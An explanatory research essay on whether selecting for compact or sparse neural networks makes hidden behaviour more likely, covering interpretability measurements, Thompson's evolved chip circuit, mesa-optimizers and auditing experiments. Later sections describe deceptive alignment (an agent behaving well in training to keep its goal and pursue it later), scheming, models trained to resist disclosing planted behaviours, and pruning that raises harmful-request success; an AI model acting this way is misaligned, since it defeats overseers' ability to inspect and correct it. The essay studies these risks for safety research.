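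Causal scrubbing is stricter still. It replaces the activity of a supposedly irrelevant node with its value on another input, and also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully pass, and that the first replacement alone was much harder to satisfy than ablation with averages. They argue that freezing nodes at their averages is more likely to damage a circuit than to make it look better than it is. The nonsense task shows that a search can get round this kind of safeguard, at least when it sets deleted nodes to zero, as the replication did. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits. Using averages might have given more faithful ones, but matching a pronoun to a name then takes about 100 nodes.

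These objections apply to the method of extracting circuits, which could also produce false circuits in a dense model. They don't show that sparse training fails to make models more readable. They also don't cast doubt on the mistakes with long lists, because those occurred in the complete model. The sixteenfold difference in circuit size is less certain, and someone would have to measure it again with a search that rejects unfaithful circuits.

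### Testing one weight at a time

A way round circuit extraction is to delete a single weight and leave everything else in place. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for samples of the non-zero weights in four models. They asked whether a short rule could predict when each weight matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
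2. Show those places to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is a number".
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure how much of the damage disappears. Then restore it only where the rule does not apply, and measure again.
4. Keep the best rule and test it on new text.

If L is the normal loss, L₀ the loss without the weight and L₁ the loss with the weight restored where the rule applies, then

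recovery = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L)

The inverse score uses the same formula, but with the weight present only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule does not apply lowers the loss to 2.3408, the inverse is 0.2. The rule's final score is the lower of recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a final score of at least 0.75 and rejected any rule that applied to more than half of the text.

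The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. The last column shows the strictest test, which averages over ten separate samples of new text and requires a result clearly better than chance. The two story models come from the replication and have the same architecture.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
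| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the best comparison, since they differ in sparsity but not in architecture. On the strictest test, the sparse model's share of interpretable weights was more than six times the denser one's. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which is higher than this test supports. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to 30 points but not the order of the four models.

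Some of the gap arises because dense models spread computation across so many weights that deleting one rarely has an effect large enough to measure well. But the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strictest test.

Single weights can also be more informative than the neuron they belong to. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, but the rules for its nine non-zero input weights distinguish between one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. In the circuit for closing strings, one weight matters only inside an open string. Rules based on the current token alone could not describe it. The best of them scored −0.98, compared with 0.83 for a rule that could also use the previous eight tokens.

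Most non-zero weights failed the strictest test, even in the sparse models. Some may have a clear role that a short rule about nearby tokens can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. A successful rule predicts when a weight matters, but not what the weight contributes. A low score for a dense model doesn't rule out a good explanation in other terms, since dense models' features usually correspond to directions across many neurons.

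### Few active neurons instead of few weights

Sparse weights are one way to make a model easier to read, and limiting how many neurons can be active is another. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) took the second approach in *Sparse Transformer*, keeping all the weights in a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons outside its attention heads, but only the eight most active affect the output for each token.

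A language model scored a neuron's readability by describing the texts that activated it most strongly, then using that description to guess whether the neuron would be active in 20 new examples. Random guessing scores 0.5. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with equal loss and 0.667 for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Adding neurons therefore raised the score a little, and limiting their activity raised it much more.

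Korznikov and colleagues also extracted circuits for single predictions, typically with about 12 neurons. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat" almost as confidently as the full model. They found these circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, so the doubts about ablation apply here too, and matching one prediction constrains a circuit even less than performing a whole task. The neuron scores don't depend on ablation and are better evidence.

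The readable model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with equal loss. Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense replacement to imitate the sparse layers. Each neuron in the replacement combined the roles of about 150 neurons from the sparse layers.

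## Can selection for compactness hide behaviour?

Selection for compactness can hide behaviour without anyone intending it. A particular behaviour would probably be harder to find in Korznikov and colleagues' dense replacement than in the sparse layers it imitates. But selection for compactness alone can't favour a network on the grounds that inspectors fail to understand it.

### Three senses of "hidden"

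A behaviour is unreadable if people can't detect it by examining the network's weights and internal activity. The pentagon network was partly unreadable, because two of its features together looked exactly like a third. A behaviour is untriggered if no test input has brought it out. For example, a network that relies on Marty and colleagues' colour rule can pass every test until the relation between colour and answer changes. A behaviour is concealed if selection kept the structure that produces it because inspectors failed to detect it.

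Most methods for making compact networks try to maximise something like

score = performance − λ × size

where λ sets how heavily size counts. Neither performance nor size depends on whether anyone can read the network. Two networks that perform equally well and are equally small get the same score, even if one is transparent and the other is a tangle. Unreadable networks can still win if small networks happen to be harder to read, and untriggered behaviour can survive because performance covers only the inputs in the test. But nothing in the score rewards a network for escaping inspection.

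Selection can hide a behaviour only if inspection results affect which networks are kept. Suppose a developer makes 100 compact networks, 20 of them have an unwanted behaviour, and an inspector detects it in 15 of those 20. The developer discards the 15. Inspection has made the behaviour less common, but the inspector missed it in all 5 of the remaining 85 networks that have it. If the developer then breeds new networks from the 85, as an evolutionary search would, whatever made the behaviour hard to detect in those 5 can spread. Discarding networks because of inspection results causes this, and it would have the same effect on large networks.

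### Thompson's tone detector

A strange example of accidental hiding comes from electronics. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a reprogrammable chip of 64 × 64 small logic cells. The algorithm could use only a 10 × 10 corner, where a string of 1,800 bits set each cell's function and its connections to neighbouring cells.

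The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is difficult without a clock because a signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 100,000 nanoseconds.

Evolution started with 50 random strings. In each generation, a computer loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two tones. The best string survived unchanged, and mutated and recombined copies of good strings filled the other 49 places. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors.

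Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Tracing every connection back from the output ruled out about half of them. Next, a program repeatedly picked a cell at random and held its output constant, keeping the change if the circuit still worked and undoing it otherwise. This left 32 cells that Thompson couldn't hold constant without harming the circuit. Some of them had no path of connections to the output, yet holding one of these constant severely damaged the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

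The circuit also depended on conditions that had varied little during evolution. It worked perfectly across the 10 °C range in which it evolved, but outside it, at 23.5 °C and 43 °C, its output flickered for one of the tones. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the previously best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

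The wiring diagram left out parts of the mechanism, and the tests had not triggered the failures. Selection depended only on output voltages and involved no inspector, so nothing here was concealed.

The circuit is weaker evidence about compactness. The limit of 100 cells was fixed, and the score did not penalise using more of them. Thompson suggests an indirect pressure towards a small working core, because mutations have fewer chances to damage a circuit that depends on fewer cells. Each copy received 2.7 mutations on average. If all 1,800 bits mattered, about 7% of copies would escape damage, but if only the bits for 32 cells mattered, about 42% would. These percentages only illustrate the mechanism, and Thompson had no larger or smaller version of the circuit for comparison. The circuit's strangeness seems more likely to come from the freedom to use any physical effect on the chip than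 from its size.

A neural network running as software has no stray physical coupling between its parts. Apart from small rounding effects, its weights determine its output, so someone who has the weights has the whole mechanism. An inspector can still go wrong by trusting a simplified diagram of the network, and some circuits extracted from sparse language models have been misleading in this way.

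Even a circuit as odd as Thompson's could be partly understood. Engineers who probed it later found that the unconnected cells lay on or beside signal paths where timing was critical. They couldn't explain the basic timing effect, but they showed that the circuit returned to a fixed state in every cycle of the tone, which made slow changes in its behaviour very unlikely.

### The argument from compression to internal search

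A more serious concern is that compactness might favour networks with goals of their own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that itself searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on some goal. The training program also has a goal, its loss or reward, but the network's goal may be different. Their analysis supports the following argument:

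1. Training and selection favour compact networks.
2. A search procedure with a goal is a compact way to produce a great deal of good behaviour.
3. That goal can agree with the intended one on every test and differ elsewhere.
4. People who inspect the network may not find the difference.

If all four are true, pressure for compactness makes hidden goals more likely, with no need for concealment.

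Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second step with a maze. Suppose the route out passes 1,000 junctions, each with two possible turns. A list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits. If a general maze-solving program takes 4,000 bits, the list is the shorter solution. With 10,000 junctions, the program is shorter, and it also solves every other maze. A training process that strongly favoured short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver even if it used only one maze.

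### Fewer weights or fewer bits

The argument is about description length, but most compact networks come from methods that measure size by the number of weights. A heavily pruned network can still have a description long enough to hold a huge collection of special rules, so pruning does little to favour a search procedure over those rules.

Pruning usually happens after the parent model has finished training, and the retraining afterwards is brief, so neither is likely to produce a new algorithm. But if the parent already contains an internal search algorithm, the compact model may retain it.

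The argument fits sparse training and architecture search better, because they influence what the network learns. Hubinger and colleagues list sparse connections among the constraints that push training towards simple solutions. They also describe an "information funnel" in biology, where evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, so the plan for the brain has to be compact. They suggest that a search over architectures might have a similar funnel. In ordinary architecture search, however, only the architecture passes through the funnel, and training then sets every weight directly.

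Lan and colleagues evolved their networks under the pressure the argument describes, because selection counted every bit. The successful networks contained counters rather than search procedures. But these tasks have short direct solutions, and Hubinger and colleagues expect no internal search in such cases. Their example is noughts and crosses, which can be played perfectly by following a few simple rules.

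### Search is short to write but slow to run

Following a list of turns through a maze takes one step per junction, but a general maze solver may have to explore much of the maze. The solver takes fewer bits to store but more computation to run, and a trained network has limited computation for each output. A language model with 32 layers passes each token through those layers once, whether its weights encode a search or a collection of rules of thumb, so any capacity it uses for search is unavailable for better rules.

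Hubinger and colleagues accept this point. They expect penalties on description length to encourage internal search and penalties on running time to discourage it. Practical compression often penalises running time too. Removing half of a model's layers, for example, halves the number of steps it can take per token, although deleting single weights leaves that number unchanged. Networks that carry information from one step to the next have more time for search, so search is more plausible in a looped puzzle solver, which applies one small block of weights many times, than in a shallow classifier.

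Internal search could also appear for a reason that has nothing to do with size. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate behaviours. Suppose training supplies P bits, and the network will face N situations that each need a different response. If the network does x bits of searching itself in each situation, and building that ability uses up f(x) bits of training, then each situation receives

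(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of optimisation in total. Let P be 1,000, and let each bit of internal search cost 10 bits of training. With 5 situations, spending all the training on ready-made responses gives 200 bits per situation, and spending it all on search gives 100. With 100 situations, the figures are 10 and 100. Varied tasks therefore favour internal search in large networks too. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it shows why keeping a network large would not rule out the problem.

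Selecting for compactness might even remove some hidden goals, if compactness means using as little computation as possible. In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", a goal-directed process that solves the problem only because doing so serves some other goal. Each gate in such a circuit runs once, so the number of gates measures computation as well as size. Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit would not contain a daemon. If part of a circuit computes whether to solve the problem and the answer is always "yes", a smaller circuit could omit that part and solve the problem directly. This is hard to prove because the parts of a circuit can be so entangled that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller one.

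Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gives a conditional counterexample. Suppose that for some range of tasks, the smallest circuit trains a model on the data it receives and then runs that model, and that for one of these tasks the trained model is deceptive, meaning that it performs well only to get selected. Then the smallest circuit for a single task that combines them all contains the same training procedure, so it will sometimes produce a deceptive model.

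One commenter objected that the smallest circuit would store the finished solutions. Hubinger answered that stored solutions take up more space with every added task, while a learning procedure doesn't. A later commenter under Christiano's post found the counterexample reasonably convincing, but asked whether selection for small circuits causes the deception or only fails to prevent it. The second seems closer to the truth, because the deceptive model comes from the training procedure inside the circuit, and nothing makes that procedure favour small circuits.

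### Goals that agree on every test

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors earns the same reward as one that seeks red things until it meets a blue door, or a red object that isn't a door. Large networks have this problem too. The behavioural selection model, a 2025 analysis from Redwood Research, starts from the observation that very different motivations can lead to behaviour that training rewards.

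Selection for compactness can decide between goals that produce equally good results in training. Many more goals agree with the intended one during training than agree with it everywhere, so Hubinger and colleagues expect some of the wrong ones to have shorter descriptions. If the intended goal takes 20 bits to write down, there are about a million shorter strings, and tests would have to rule out every one that describes a goal with equally good results in training. A single test can rule out many, but the number of shorter strings doubles with every bit added to the intended goal's description.

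Christiano's argument about small circuits doesn't help with the red-door agent, because "reach something red" involves no extra reasoning that a smaller circuit could leave out. Recognising red may even take less computation than recognising a door. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think a penalty on running time can both help and harm, since it discourages internal search but favours substitute goals that take little computation in any search that does arise.

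Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that we can't infer the probability of getting a bad goal from the number of possible bad goals. Counting alone would also predict that trained networks never generalise, because far more settings of the weights fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. Networks usually do generalise, so the result depends on which solutions training favours. This is a good reply to an argument that treats all goals as equally likely. An argument from compactness is based on a property that training might favour, so it withstands this objection if training favours that property strongly enough.

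A network with a model of its own training could also behave well in tests on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that will run five times. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in either of the first two runs, the trainers change its goal to A, so going to B in the first run gives it only one visit. If it goes to A in both, the trainers leave its goal unchanged and it can visit B in the remaining three runs.

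This behaviour, called deceptive alignment, requires the network to have a goal that covers what happens after its weights change, have some model of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Compactness doesn't create any of these conditions. Planning to deceive also uses weights and computation, so a strict limit on either could hinder it.

### How much a simpler goal could save

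Carlsmith, in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, examines a closely related argument about schemers, which are models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Schemers can have many different goals, so selection for simplicity might find a simpler goal among them than the one the developers intended. Carlsmith points out that "simplicity" can mean several things in this argument:

- Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program someone would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. It depends on the choice of language.
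- Parameter simplicity is roughly the number of weights the network uses for the algorithm.
- Trivial simplicity is just a high probability of being selected. An argument that uses it as a reason to expect selection is circular.

Carlsmith finds parameter simplicity the most convincing reason why training would favour simple algorithms, because an algorithm that uses fewer weights leaves more weights available for other tasks.

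But the saving from a simpler goal looks very small. Carlsmith considers a model with a trillion weights that knows at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. If at most 1% of the weights represent these concepts, each concept takes at most a million weights on average, so leaving out an average one would save at most a millionth of the model.

Even that figure is too high, because a schemer would still need the concept of honesty to understand what its trainers want. The goal of being honest only has to point to that concept. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one weight per bit, a simpler pointer saves at most about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Scheming may also need extra machinery, such as reasoning about when to stop behaving well, which could take more weights than the simpler goal saves.

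Fifty weights are a larger share of a compact model, but they would still be only one part in 100,000 of a puzzle solver with 5 million weights. That is far too little to affect the choice between candidates in a typical pruning or architecture search, where noise in the test scores is much larger. But with an exact description-length objective, every bit affects the score. In Abudy and colleagues' experiments, a wrong network scored 243 bits better than a perfect one on Dyck-2, so a saving of 50 bits could decide between two networks that predict equally well.

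Carlsmith also notes that if selection for simple goals were very strong and the path of training didn't matter, a network trained to collect gold coins might end up with a goal such as maximising hydrogen, just because that goal was the simplest. Carlsmith doubts this, and concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be quite small.

### Do inspectors miss more in compact models?

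The last step of the argument is that inspection may fail, but compactness matters here only if inspection fails more often on compact models. Existing measurements disagree about whether it does. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) scored image classifiers by the similarity of the images that strongly activate the same unit. This score had a correlation of 0.092 with the share of weights pruned, which is not significant. Frankle and Bau also found no effect until pruning began to reduce accuracy.

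*Concept-Monitor* (2023) reports that the share of interpretable neurons in a late layer rose after each round of lottery ticket pruning and rewinding, before any retraining. Many of the new interpretable neurons detected simple concepts such as colours, while the number of neurons that detected textures fell. Similarly, Bebchuk and Shavit found that deleting weights was enough to create useful codes in their toy networks.

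These scores describe typical neurons, but an inspector may be looking for one particular behaviour. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) studied the refusal direction, a direction in a language model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses a request. It found that pruning usually changed where in the model this direction comes from, while quantisation did not. An inspector using a tool fitted to the parent could therefore check the wrong part of the pruned model. In Llama 2, magnitude pruning also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 16% to 60%, whereas the rate was 17% after pruning with Wanda.

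A pruned model can also keep giving correct answers after its mechanism has changed. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examined circuits already identified in unpruned models, such as one that picks out the indirect object of a sentence. Pruning can disable such a circuit or reverse its effect. If other parts of the model still produce the right answer, an accuracy test will not detect the damage, which might appear only on unusual inputs or after further training.

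### An experiment that could decide the question

None of these studies measured whether people find a known behaviour less often as a model becomes more compact. *AuditBench* (2026) comes close to the right design, though it wasn't made to test compression. It contains 56 language models with planted behaviours, many of them trained to resist disclosing those behaviours. An investigator agent, itself a language model with a set of tools, questions each model over several turns, then tries to name the behaviour. Some of the tools only prompt the model, while others examine its internals. The agent's success varied greatly with how the behaviour had been planted, and it did best with tools that only prompt.

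The same approach could test compactness:

1. Train several parent models with different planted behaviours, and matching parents without them.
2. Compress each parent to several sizes, using separate runs for deleting weights, removing neurons and shortening the description length.
3. Adjust each compact model until the planted behaviour appears as often as in the parent, in response to the same inputs, and ordinary performance is also the same.
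4. Give copies of the parents the same further training without compressing them.
5. Ask inspectors who don't know which models are which to look for planted behaviour, with the same time and tools for every model.

The result at each size would be

detection = (share of planted behaviours correctly identified) − (share of clean models wrongly flagged)

The subtraction is necessary because an inspector who flags every compact model as suspicious would otherwise seem to do well.

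The hardest part of testing whether compactness hides a behaviour would be keeping the behaviour constant. *ToxScreen* (2026) pruned models with planted behaviours that a trigger sets off, aiming to remove the behaviours without harming general ability. This worked for a behaviour that suppressed refusals, provided the pruning removed whole components. A behaviour that changed the sentiment of the model's answers was more persistent. Removing half of the components reduced its success rate from 46% to about 26%, but accuracy on general knowledge also fell, from 58% to about 44%. In some cases the behaviour became stronger as the rest of the model deteriorated. If inspectors missed a behaviour that appeared half as often after pruning, nobody could tell whether they missed it because the compact model was harder to read or because the behaviour was rarer.

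Some groups of inspectors should only prompt the models, and others should only examine their internals. If only the groups examining internals detected the behaviour less often after compression, compression would have made it harder to read from the internals. If only the prompting groups did, compression would have made it harder to trigger with the inputs they tried. The groups examining internals should also test both tools fitted to the parent model and tools refitted to each compact model. The refusal results suggest that the parent's tools would do worse after pruning. Refitted tools might do about as well as before when pruning only deletes weights, but worse when it removes neurons and forces features to share the remaining ones.

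The experiment would need about 97 independent audits at each model size to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the audit success rate from 60% to 40%. AuditBench has only 56 models, so auditing each one once would not be enough. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compressed models in this way, held a planted behaviour constant and measured the change in detection.

A second set of runs could test for concealment. At each size, the researchers would discard every model in which inspectors found the behaviour, and breed or train the next models from the rest. They would then have new inspectors examine the resulting models and compare detection with that in the original runs, where inspection did not affect selection. Any extra fall in detection would come from discarding the models in which the first inspectors found the behaviour.
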